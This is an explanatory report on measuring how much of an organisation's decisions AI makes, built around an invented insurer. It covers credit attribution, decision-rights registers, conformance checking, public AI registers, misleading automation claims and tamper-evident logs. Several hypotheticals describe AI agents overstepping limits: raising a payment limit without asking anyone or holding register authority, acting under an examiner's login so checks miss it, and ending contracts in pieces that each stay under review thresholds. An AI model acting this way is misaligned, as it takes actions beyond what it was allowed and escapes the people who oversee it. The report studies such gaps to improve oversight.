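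It is uncertain how accurate these methods are on real organisations. Lu and colleagues report that existing detectors do well on clean logs but that noise can make them much worse. Their own method performed well on both artificial and real logs. *A Conformance Checking-based Approach for Drift Detection in Business Processes* (Gallego-Fontenla, Vidal and Lama, 2019) improved on earlier accuracy, but its method was tested on 68 synthetic logs and only for sudden changes. Synthetic logs are convenient because the researcher knows exactly when each change happened. Gallego-Fontenla, Vidal and Lama point out that in a real log it is hard to tell a change from an unusual case.

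Even a correct alarm doesn't identify a configuration decision. Refusals might rise because of a new model version, a new contract with hospitals or an epidemic. Two changes can also cancel each other out. If the insurer raised the payment limit but removed some treatments from the automatic list, the overall share might stay at 85% while thousands of claims moved in each direction. Drift detection is therefore most useful for choosing which weeks to search for a ticket, and which staff to ask if there isn't one.

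### Finland's deployment decisions

Finland tries to ensure that public agencies record the original choice to automate. Legislation in force since 1 May 2023 sets requirements for how agencies design, document, deploy and monitor automated decision-making, according to Traficom, the transport and communications agency. An agency must make a formal *deployment decision* about each procedure. PRH, the patent and registration office, publishes these decisions with information about the procedure and its conditions.

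A deployment decision on Työmarkkinatori, the state's job-market site, shows what such a record can contain. It covers statements that officials would otherwise issue when someone starts or ends a job search. It specifies when the automated procedure applies, names the laws that permit it and gives reasons. An analyst could enter the decision in the table of settings and link it to every statement the software later issued.

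The rules leave out some kinds of automation. PRH explains that the law doesn't count it as automated decision-making when its software drafts a decision for an official. The same reasoning would exclude the insurer's Group B, even if the examiners approved everything unread. AI may also be rare in the procedures the law covers. Traficom says that it doesn't use learning AI to make automated decisions and that an official decides any case requiring individual assessment.

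There is little evidence on how well the law works, and most of it comes from the agencies themselves. They publish procedures, and Finnish Customs says it sometimes picks suitable cases for manual processing, partly at random, to check quality. The law also gave organisations time to adapt, and *Automated decision-making*, by the pension insurer Varma, mentions an 18-month transition period. But a published procedure doesn't show whether the official who signed it understood the software. It also wouldn't show a later change, such as the insurer's new payment limit, unless the agency documented that too.

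### Who gets the credit for a claim?

Once an analyst has found the configuration decision, they can count the claims it settled in several ways. The simplest is to credit each claim to whatever closed it, as in the insurer's figures so far. This shows how many patients had a person consider their case. In Michigan it would have shown that software was accusing people of fraud without anyone reviewing each case. But it doesn't show who chose the rules, and it credits a claim to a fixed rule even if an AI agent wrote that rule.

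The alternative is to attribute the decision on each claim to whoever set the rule. This works for assigning responsibility, since officials in Michigan shouldn't escape blame just because software carried out their instructions. But it fails as a measure of human input, because it would count all the Michigan findings as human decisions.

Crediting the rule-setter also gives unstable results when AI changes a setting. Suppose that an AI agent at the insurer, with permission to adjust payment limits, raises the limit to $1,000 without asking anyone. If the agent gets credit for every claim that the rule closes, the AI share jumps to 86%, although 80% of all claims would have been paid automatically anyway. Crediting it only with the claims that its change affected gives 6%. The table compares this with the manager making the same change:

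| Way of counting | AI share if the manager raised the limit | AI share if the agent raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Credit whatever closed the claim | 5% | 5% |
| Credit whoever last set the rule, for every claim it closes | 0% | 86% |
| Credit whoever last set the rule, only for claims the change affected | 0% | 6% |

It is better to report two layers, one for how each claim was closed and one for who chose the settings that changed its handling. The insurer would publish 5% for the first layer in both cases, and either 0% or 6% for the second. The insurer shouldn't add the two figures, because a claim can belong to both layers. For example, a learned model might refuse a claim using a threshold that an AI agent had chosen.

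The second layer needs a rule for overlapping changes. If the manager raises the limit to $800 and the agent later raises it to $1,000, the analyst can credit the manager with the claims between the old limit and $800, and the agent with those between $800 and $1,000. If a claim needs both a higher limit and an addition to the list of covered treatments, the insurer should report it as joint, since crediting either setting with all such claims would be arbitrary.

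AI-written code makes it harder to identify who chose a setting. If a manager asks for a limit of $1,000 and a coding agent writes the change, the manager chose the limit, even though AI wrote every line. But the request may not say whether the limit applies to each claim or to the whole bill. If a hospital sends one bill containing twelve claims of $900 each, the full $10,800 would be paid automatically under a per-claim limit, whereas a per-bill limit would send the bill to an examiner. An agent that picks one of these without asking has made a configuration decision, much as the Dutch designers did when they had to interpret the rules on travel expenses.

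The tests for an examiner's approval also apply when a person approves an agent's change. A manager had real input into the new limit if they saw a replay of the 60,000 affected claims and could have rejected the change, but not if they merged the code without reading it. The person who originally gave the agent permission to change limits also made a configuration decision, which a register of decision rights might record. But crediting that person with everything the agent later did would hide the choices the agent made.

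Zouridis and colleagues expect AI to replace today's software engineers and data analysts in turn. If so, the second layer will matter more, and so will the way it weights changes. Suppose the insurer makes 200 configuration changes in a year. Agents make 150 of them, affecting 3,000 claims, and people make the other 50, affecting 97,000. AI made 75% of the changes but accounts for 3% of the affected claims. One further change by an agent, to the payment limit, would raise that 3% to 39%.

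## What do registers of decision rights add?

If an AI agent raises the insurer's payment limit, a change ticket can show what it did but not necessarily whether it had the right to do it. That depends on the decision-rights register, which is often spread over several documents:

| Document | What it lists | A possible entry for the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule of delegated authority | Which posts may commit the organisation, and up to what amount | Examiners may refuse claims up to $5,000, senior examiners up to $50,000 |
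| Responsibility matrix | Who does each task and who answers for it | Refusing a claim: examiner responsible, head of claims accountable, medical director consulted, patient informed |
| DMN decision table | The conditions and result of each rule | If the treatment is covered and costs less than $500, pay |
| AI permission list | What AI systems may do, and with what approval | model-02 may recommend a refusal, but an examiner must approve it |

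A schedule of delegated authority usually lists posts, not accounts, so the analyst needs staff records to confirm that examiner-214 was an examiner on 2 March. In a responsibility matrix, "responsible" means doing the work, so the insurer could list both model-02 and the examiner as responsible, and the matrix wouldn't show which of them settles the refusal.

Decision Model and Notation (DMN) is a standard from the Object Management Group, an industry consortium. It sets out rules as tables that software can run. The insurer's table might have three rows:

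| Covered? | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Below $500 | Pay |
| Yes | $500 or more | Send to model-02, then to an examiner |
| No | Any | Send to an examiner |

The insurer can declare the table "unique", which means that no two rows may apply to the same claim. DMN also has optional fields for recording which part of the organisation makes a decision and which part owns it. If the claims software runs this table directly, the table stays accurate because anyone who raises the payment limit has to change it. A schedule or a matrix can become inaccurate because staff can ignore it without updating it.

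### Finding decisions that nobody had the right to make

*Conformance checking* is the branch of process mining that compares a log with a description of how the process should run. To check decision rights, the analyst turns each register entry into a test that specifies an actor, a kind of decision, a limit and the dates when the entry applied. Software then compares every decision in the log with the entry in force at the time:

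| Decision in the log | Settled by | Register entry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $300 | rules-01 | Rules may pay covered claims below $500 | Conforms |
| Refuse $1,500 | examiner-214 | Examiners may refuse up to $5,000 | Conforms |
| Refuse $7,200 | examiner-214 | Examiners may refuse up to $5,000 | Over the limit |
| Refuse $900 | model-02 | An examiner must approve | No right to decide |
| Pay $450 | agent-07 | None | Actor not in the register |

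Suppose the check flags 1,200 refusals in a year. Examiners made 700 of them above their limits, and model-02 made 500 with no approval. The analyst then learns that in 400 of the 700 cases, the examiners were standing in for senior colleagues who had given permission by email. That leaves 800 refusals by an actor with no right to make them, or 0.08% of the insurer's million decisions.

The check depends on correct account names. If model-02 acts through a robot with an examiner's login, its refusals will pass the check. Most of the 78,000 approvals in Group B that the insurer's audit estimated to be nominal will also pass, because an examiner with the necessary authority signed each one.

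### Why a register measures formal authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, trace the gap between formal authority (the right to decide) and real authority (effective control) to who has the information. In their model, a subordinate looks into possible projects and recommends one. The superior can always overrule him, but learning enough to choose for herself takes time and effort. If she learns enough, she picks the project she prefers, whether or not he recommended it. Otherwise, she approves his recommendation because she would probably do worse by choosing blindly, and he has real authority without formal authority.

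Let *E* be the probability that the superior learns enough to choose for herself, and *e* the probability that the subordinate has an informed recommendation. Then

**share of decisions in which the subordinate has real authority = (1 − E) × e**

In Group B, the examiner is the superior and model-02 the subordinate. The model always has a recommendation, so for simplicity *e* is 1. The audit found that 40% of approvals were real, so *E* is 0.4 and the model has real authority over 60% of the group, or 78,000 claims. If a backlog halved *E* to 0.2, the figure would rise to 104,000. The register would stay the same, because the examiners would still have the right to refuse the recommendation.

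Aghion and Tirole identify overload and urgency as two reasons why superiors lose control. They also see a benefit in this, because a subordinate who expects less interference has more reason to take the initiative. That benefit doesn't carry over easily to software. An employee may investigate more thoroughly if his boss is likely to accept his proposal, but model-02 processes a claim the same way whether or not the examiner reads it, so the insurer gains only the examiner's time when she doesn't.

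There is little research on how authority is divided between people and AI in practice. *From Automation to Augmentation* reviewed 120 papers related to human-centred work with AI and found direct evidence on the allocation of decision authority in only 14.

### Two proposals for AI developers

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI companies automate their own research. Metric 14 covers formal authority, and Metric 7 is an attempt to measure what happens in practice.

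Metric 14 is a permission list. The company would report the default level of human approval for each action, such as changing production code, starting a training run or deploying a model, and any notable exceptions. Chan and colleagues consider this fairly feasible, because a company that uses agents must already decide what they can access. The company would have to collect the permissions from its teams and update the list regularly.

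Documented permissions may not match practice, since staff might grant exceptions easily or approve actions without much thought. Actions are also hard to define precisely enough to be informative but generally enough to compare companies. A register doesn't show how reliable the AI is, so a permission to act alone could be more or less worrying than it looks.

Metric 7 is a survey about high-stakes decisions, such as whether to launch a training run, how to divide computing power between teams and whether to deploy a model. Staff would say which of these things AI had done:

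- generated the initial options that people chose from;
- provided analysis that informed the decision;
- drafted memos or other documents;
- made recommendations that people adopted without significant changes;
- flagged risks that changed the decision.

Staff would also rate how crucial AI was to the decision and describe how people had overseen it. The company could add these questions to the form that staff already complete to approve a major decision, so that they answer while their memory is fresh.

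The fourth answer comes closest to identifying an AI decision, but a careful person may also adopt a good recommendation unchanged. Chan and colleagues rate the metric's feasibility as only low to moderate because each company must first define which decisions count. They add that the answers are subjective and that researchers may understate AI's role to protect their reputations. The survey also doesn't measure whether the decisions were good. Since the results could reveal a company's strategy, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with only industry-wide totals.

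### Public registers

Several governments publish lists of the algorithms or AI systems they use. On 5 June 2026, the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) counted 1,450 descriptions and 513 affiliated organisations. Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a template and public repository, had 125 records by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that the US federal inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 uses of AI, and that agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them.

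These registers describe human involvement in different ways. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making goes furthest, because it sets the required involvement by the impact of the decision:

| Country | How the register or directive treats human involvement |
|---|---|
| Netherlands | Agencies describe in their own words how people check or adjust the results |
| United Kingdom | Agencies explain how the tool fits into a decision and what people decide or review |
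| United States | Agencies must ensure human oversight of "high-impact" uses, in proportion to the risk |
| Canada | Software may decide alone at impact levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV |

One entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register describes software that underlines personal data in documents before an agency publishes them. An employee has to look at every page and check the result, but the entry doesn't record how often she corrects the software or whether she actually looks at every page.

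The US test for a high-impact use is whether AI's output is "the principal basis" for a decision. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found 32 uses that agencies flagged as affecting rights or safety in 2024 but did not class as high-impact in 2025. For more than half of them, the agency's reason was that AI wasn't the principal basis. The insurer could say the same of Group B because an examiner signs every refusal, although the audit suggests that the model determines most of them.

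Many register entries are missing or incomplete. According to DataGuidance's *Netherlands* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations about their AI in 2024 and learned of 433 systems. Only 5% of these, or about 22, were in the Dutch register. Some of the omissions were legitimate, since 167 systems were experimental and agencies don't have to register every system. The register has since grown, but unevenly. By June 2026 Amsterdam had published 69 descriptions, while Maastricht had joined without publishing any.

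Britain's repository had six records in spring 2024. It had 59 a year later, after the government made the standard mandatory for central departments, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). The government then met a target to publish records of all the relevant tools that its departments had identified by March 2025, but the target excluded the departments' associated public bodies. Agencies may also withhold information that could, for example, prejudice law enforcement or help people game the system.

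Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact AI uses US agencies had already deployed lacked some of the required information about risk management. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), lets agencies certify common commercial AI products as a group instead of listing each use, unless the use is high-impact. An ordinary chatbot that staff consult about their cases might therefore have no entry of its own.

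Even a complete register would not give AI's share of decisions, because it counts systems rather than decisions. One entry could cover a tool that settles millions of cases, and the next a tool that nobody uses. Growth in entries can also reflect better reporting. NASA listed 425 AI uses in 2025, a rise of about 2,260% in one year, according to FedScoop. An analyst can still use a register to identify systems and then ask for their logs.

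*Dutch Comfort* (2021) criticised Amsterdam's register for showing only systems housed by the municipality and leaving out algorithms used by the police, the courts and companies that sold data to the city. An analyst who relied on such a register would miss decisions that the city had in effect bought from someone else.

### Reviewing every major decision

Registers are most useful for major decisions, such as closing a regional office or dropping a group of hospitals from a health plan. These decisions are too rare to leave much of an event log, but a schedule of delegated authority normally reserves many of them for the board or the chief executive, so the analyst can use it to start a list. If the list is short enough, reviewers can examine every decision on it, rather than a sample, by reading the documents and interviewing the people involved.

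The insurer might define a major decision as one that its schedule reserves for the board or chief executive, that commits more than $5 million, or that changes how it handles more than 50,000 claims a year. The last criterion would include the higher payment limit, which affected 60,000 claims. The reviewers search board minutes, contracts and change tickets, and find 40 such decisions from one year. If each takes 24 hours to review, all 40 take 960 hours, or about half a year's work for one person.

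For each decision, the reviewers collect the drafts, the final papers and any available records of AI use. They interview the participants separately, using questions like those in Metric 7, and ask what would have changed their minds. They also ask when each person first saw the proposal. Aghion and Tirole note that directors who wait for the finished annual report before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp it. The invented results are as follows:

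| AI's part in the decision | Decisions |
|---|---|
| None that the reviewers could find | 9 |
| Summarised information or drafted papers | 17 |
| Recommended the outcome, and people examined the recommendation | 8 |
| Recommended the outcome, and people adopted it without examining it | 4 |
| Recommended the outcome, but the reviewers couldn't tell if anyone examined it | 2 |
| Total | 40 |

In one of the four cases, a model ranked clinics by cost, and a committee dropped the bottom ten from the insurer's network after a two-minute discussion. In one of the eight cases, the board questioned a similar ranking, asked for figures on waiting times and kept two clinics that the model had recommended dropping.

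AI therefore made between 4 and 6 of the 40 decisions, or 10% to 15%. A person had signed all 40, so counting signatures would have put AI's share at zero. Because the reviewers examined every decision on the list, this range has no sampling error. A random sample of ten would have had a 30% chance of missing all four clear AI decisions.

The insurer should publish this result separately from its figures for claims, because adding 40 decisions to a million claims would have no visible effect on the total. Weighting by money would not solve the problem, because one large contract can dominate such a short list. Suppose the 40 decisions commit $800 million, including $24 million from the four AI decisions and $176 million from the two unclear ones. The AI share by value could then be anywhere from 3% to 25%, depending on whether AI made the unclear decisions.

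Small numbers also make trends hard to see. Each decision accounts for 2.5 percentage points, so a rise from 10% to 15% would mean only two more AI decisions, which could easily be due to chance.

The review can also miss AI's influence on decisions. It counts the 17 decisions for which AI only prepared the papers as human ones, although a summary that left out a good option could have determined the result. The reviewers could look for this by comparing some summaries with the original material. Participants may forget or conceal that they used a chatbot, and if they used it on their own phones, the insurer has no record to check.

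The list may be incomplete, since it isn't always clear whether or when anyone has made a strategic decision. Reviewers can check whether each of the year's largest payments, new contracts and public announcements traces back to a decision on the list. This would not catch a major change that builds up from small choices. If an agent ended 60 contracts with individual doctors over a year, each worth $100,000, the insurer might leave a whole region without a specialist. The contracts total $6 million, but none comes near the $5 million threshold, and no board paper would mention the region.

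The method also depends on major decisions remaining few. If agents began to set prices, choose suppliers and move staff between offices every day, the insurer might have 4,000 decisions that met its criteria instead of 40. Reviewing them all would take 96,000 hours, and the insurer would have to go back to sampling.

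## What keeps organisations from publishing an accurate share?

Even an insurer that had audited its claims and reviewed its major decisions might not want to publish the results. A high automation rate appeals to investors and software buyers because it suggests low costs and working technology, while a low rate can keep a firm outside laws that apply only when software decides alone. Regulators and courts have documented misleading claims that overstated automation and others that understated it.

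### Claiming too much automation

Presto Automation, a Californian company, sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. In investor presentations in 2022 and January 2023, it reported that the system completed 95% to 99% of orders automatically at its largest customer. It also reported "non-intervention" rates above 95%. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that these rates counted only intervention by the restaurants' own staff (*In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc*, 2025). When Presto introduced its own speech technology in September 2022, workers in the Philippines, India and elsewhere had to enter every order that came through it. With a more advanced version, first tested in June 2023, they entered about 70%. Presto settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

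The shopping app Nate promised to use AI to complete purchases on any website. In April 2025, prosecutors charged its former chief executive with defrauding investors, who had put in more than $40 million. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that he told investors the app worked "without human intervention" while hundreds of contractors in the Philippines made the purchases by hand. Prosecutors also allege that the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that he restricted access to the internal dashboard that displayed it. If these unproven allegations are true, the company had an accurate figure and kept it secret.

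### Claiming too little

Uber had the opposite incentive when drivers in Europe challenged account closures over alleged fraud. Under the GDPR, the drivers had stronger rights if software alone had made the decisions. Uber said its risk team in Kraków had investigated each case manually. WageIndicator's *April 2023* recounts that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found Uber hadn't shown this work to be much more than symbolic. There had been no personal contact with the drivers. The barristers' chambers Fountain Court reports that the appeal court therefore treated the decisions as solely automated, overturning the lower court on this point.

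Employers in New York City can avoid a disclosure law by how they describe their own hiring process. Local Law 144 requires an annual bias audit of software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. Software that produces a score is covered if the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, the law applies to an employer that gives the software's score 40% of the weight and two interviews 30% each. If the employer instead gave the score 30% and the interviews 35% each, the law probably wouldn't apply, provided the score never overruled the interviews.

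New York City requires employers to publish bias audits of certain hiring software. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found audits from only 18. They couldn't tell how many of the other 373 had broken the law, because an employer without an audit might not use such software or might have decided that its software wasn't covered. Publishing an audit can also expose an employer to discrimination claims that cost more than the city's fines. A firm that had to publish its AI share would have similar reasons to define AI decisions narrowly.

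### How a target changes the log

A target gives staff a reason to change what the log records. Suppose a regulator asks insurers for an explanation if more than 75% of their logged decisions have no human event. The invented insurer, at 85%, adds a "confirm all" button to its payment screen. A clerk uses it to confirm 100,000 Group A claims, 500 at a time. Those 200 clicks lower the logged share to 75%, although staff have considered no more claims than before.

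A manager with a bonus for automation could inflate the logged share. Examiners could work out the result of all 20,000 Group C claims in a spreadsheet, then enter codes that make a fixed rule pay or refuse them. If the extract left out the entry of the codes, the logged share would rise from 85% to 87%, even though people would be doing the same work.

An audit of sampled claims would expose both tricks if the auditors looked beyond the log. After the 200 clicks, the audited share without real human input would still be about 91%, so the gap between the logged and audited shares would grow from 6 points to 16. Publishing both figures every year would make such a change visible.

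### Staff as the subject of the data

Even organisations acting in good faith face obstacles. To test whether approvals were real, an organisation has to measure how long each employee takes and how often that employee disagrees with the software. The organisation can also use this information to rank or dismiss employees.

Pika, Wynn and colleagues showed how much a log can reveal about individuals in *An Extensible Framework for Analysing Resource Behaviour Using Event Logs*. They used 1,731 loan applications handled by 220 people at a German bank over 43 weeks, and charted the behaviour of the ten busiest. Applications involving one employee typically took about 25 days, compared with about 15 for the others. That employee might have caused the delays, or might have been an expert who received the hardest cases, so an insurer that acted on approval times alone could punish its best examiner.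 Pika and colleagues also point out that someone who gets faster at a task may have gained experience or may be rushing.

The GDPR protects employees as well as customers. An employer needs a legal basis for timing its staff, must tell them what it is doing, and may use only the data that the purpose requires. In Germany, section 87 of the Works Constitution Act also gives works councils, which employees elect, a right of co-determination over technical devices designed to monitor behaviour or performance. German labour courts apply this to systems capable of such monitoring, even if the employer doesn't intend it. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides.

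A German insurer with a works council would need an agreement before it timed its examiners' approvals. An existing agreement might let the insurer use the claims log to handle claims but not to evaluate individuals. The council could have good reason to object if managers had set quotas that left no time to read the files, since the examiners might be blamed for the quick approvals.

### What privacy costs the estimate

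Analysts can alter a log to protect the people in it, but each method removes something that the estimate may need:

| Method | Example | What the estimate loses |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudonyms | "examiner-214" becomes "person-58" | Auditors can't question the examiner unless someone keeps a key |
| Team averages | One review time for ten examiners | Fast and slow examiners look the same |
| Rounded times | 11:31:05 and 11:42:30 both become 11:00 | A review of eleven minutes looks like one of no time |
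| Removing unusual cases | The analyst deletes claims with a rare sequence of steps | Many of the claims that people handled |
| Random noise | Software slightly changes each published count | Accuracy, especially for small groups |

Among the ways to hide employees' identities, pseudonyms reduce the accuracy of the estimate least, provided each person keeps the same code and the log still separates people from software. But colleagues may recognise an insurer's claims examiner by her shifts, and the data remain personal under the GDPR as long as the insurer can link the codes to names.

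How much a privacy method limits an analysis depends on the question. *Privacy-Preserving Process Mining in Healthcare* explains that methods for discovering a process usually need only the order of the steps, not their times. An insurer could delete every timestamp, keep the order and still map its claims process, but it could no longer measure how long examiners took. Rafiei and van der Aalst (2021), in *Privacy-Preserving Data Publishing in Process Mining*, warn that altering data for privacy can make the results incorrect or misleading.

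Removing unusual cases can bias the share without leaving an obvious gap. Group C claims have long and varied histories because examiners work them individually. If the insurer deleted 15,000 of these 20,000 claims for having rare sequences, the share of claims with no human event would rise only from 85% to 86% by count, but from 26% to 39% by value.

With random noise, the cost depends on whom the insurer wants to protect. *Differential privacy*, a formal method, adds enough noise to hide whether any one person's data are included in a count. With the most common type of noise, the average size of the change is

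**average noise = largest effect of one person on the count ÷ ε**

where *ε* sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller value protects people more. Take *ε* = 1. To protect a patient with one claim, the software changes the count by an average of 1, which doesn't matter in a million. To protect an examiner who approved 13,000 claims, it has to change the count by an average of 13,000, or 1.3 percentage points of all claims. For Group B alone, that is 10 points.

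The insurer can avoid much of this loss by doing the sensitive calculation before it removes any detail. Software could compare each exact review time with the threshold for that kind of claim, then pass on only the number of approvals that were too fast. A works council might accept this more readily than a chart of named examiners. But outsiders would have to trust the threshold and the calculation, unless an auditor bound to secrecy could check both against the original log.

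Few researchers have studied how the people concerned see these trade-offs. *Process Mining and Perceived Privacy Violations*, a pilot study by Zuidema-Tempel, Bukhsh and colleagues (2023), found only a few earlier studies of process mining and privacy, and these dealt mainly with technical methods.

### Records that disappear or change

An estimate can also be checked only if the records behind it still exist. Privacy law pushes firms to delete personal data that they no longer need, while the EU AI Act generally requires them to keep the logs it covers for only six months. If the insurer deleted its records of opened files after six months, an auditor who arrived in January could test approvals only from July onwards. The insurer could instead keep these records longer for a random 1% of Group B claims, or 1,300 claims a year, which is more than four times as many as the auditors checked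 in that group.

Published figures can disappear too. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting 116 bias audits under New York's hiring law. Employers and auditors often overwrote an old audit by posting the new one at the same web address. One report disappeared before the researchers had properly saved it, so they had to leave it out. An insurer could likewise hide a change in its AI share by replacing last year's figure with one that used a new definition.

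Someone with access to the database could also edit the log itself, for instance by changing "model-02" to "examiner-214" on a refusal. A *tamper-evident* log makes such edits detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short code, or fingerprint, that changes completely if one character of the text changes. The software calculates a fingerprint for each record from that record and the previous fingerprint:

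**fingerprintᵢ = hash(fingerprintᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ)**

If someone later edits record 500, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither do the later ones. An insider could hide the edit by recalculating them all. To prevent this, the insurer has to give the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as its auditor, every night. If an insider then edits an old record, the recalculated chain won't end in the fingerprint the auditor holds.

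This proves that nobody has changed or removed a record since the insurer handed over the fingerprint. It doesn't prove that the record was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded every decision. If a robot refuses a claim under examiner 214's login, the chain will preserve the wrong name. It will also preserve the 200 clicks on the "confirm all" button.

### When another firm makes the decision

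Presto's rate shows how much a published share can depend on which workers an organisation counts. At the restaurants using Presto's own technology, it could have been true that local staff didn't intervene in 95% of orders, but the workers abroad were also part of the process that produced each order. Before September 2022, Presto relied entirely on another company's technology and published that supplier's rates without independently verifying them. The SEC found that Presto lacked a detailed understanding of how much human involvement the supplier's system required.

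The invented insurer would face the same problem if it outsourced claims. Suppose an outside contractor decides 100,000 of the claims in Group A and sends the results overnight in a file, and the insurer's software carries them out. The insurer's log shows no human event for any of these claims. If the contractor's staff decided 60,000 of them, the share decided without human input falls from 85% to 79%. If a learned model at the contractor decided the other 40,000, and the insurer had counted them as decided by fixed rules, the AI share rises from 5% to 9%.

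The insurer should count these claims, because their outcomes bind it, and should ask the contractor for the actor type of each decision. If the contractor publishes its own share, anyone adding up figures for the industry must avoid counting the same claims twice.

A vendor's model is harder to examine. Most employers covered by New York's law lease their hiring software, and *Null Compliance* explains that neither they nor their auditors typically have access to the vendor's internal systems and training data, so an employer may be unable to tell whether a score came from a fixed rule or a learned model. The law places its duties on employers because the city has little power over vendors based elsewhere. An employer could make access a condition of the contract, but a small customer of a large shared platform may lack the bargaining power.

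### Who could check the figure?

Several outsiders could verify a published share, but their access differs:

| Who checks | Access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Financial auditor | Payments, approvals and the systems behind the accounts | An automation rate is usually outside the audit |
| Securities regulator | Internal records and messages, once it investigates | It may act years after publication |
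| Court | Evidence that the parties have to produce | It examines the claimants' cases, not the whole organisation |
| Agency enforcing a disclosure law | Depends on the law, sometimes little beyond published reports and complaints | Firms may decide for themselves whether the law applies |
| Evaluator at an AI laboratory | Whatever the laboratory agrees to provide | The laboratory can restrict what the evaluator publishes |

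Financial auditors already have the skills and much of the access needed to check a published rate, but a rate in an investor presentation isn't part of the financial statements they audit. A firm could pay them to check it separately.

Regulators can obtain internal messages, as the SEC did from Presto, whose executives had discussed the misleading rates. One executive wrote in January 2023 that all orders "are processed by humans". But the SEC issued its order two years later, and Presto had begun correcting its filings only after it learned of the investigation.

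Courts can also demand evidence, though a company may resist. Uber argued that explaining its decisions would reveal trade secrets. Personnel Today reported that a court ordered Uber in October 2023 to pay two drivers €584,000 for failing to comply with an appeal ruling. The foundation WIE International alleges in a 2026 collective action that Uber breaches the GDPR's ban on solely automated decisions.

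Supervision can be weak when the regulator has no power to inspect, as in New York City. According to *Null Compliance*, the city's hiring law relies on complaints and doesn't give the enforcing agency the power to investigate proactively. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. The city also has trouble overseeing its own software. State auditors noted in August that it relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use (City & State, 2026).

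Evaluators' access to AI laboratories depends mostly on agreements, and a laboratory can still limit what they publish, as Anthropic did by redacting evidence from METR's assessment. Evaluators embedded in a laboratory could follow its measures continuously instead of relying on a single visit. But a nonprofit such as METR has no legal power to demand a record the laboratory prefers to withhold.

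If the insurer picked the 600 claims for its own audit, it could leave out the embarrassing ones or tidy their files beforehand. A supervisor could prevent this by collecting the log's latest fingerprint, then drawing the claims at random and asking for their files the same day. The supervisor would also need the right to inspect the log of any contractor that decided claims.
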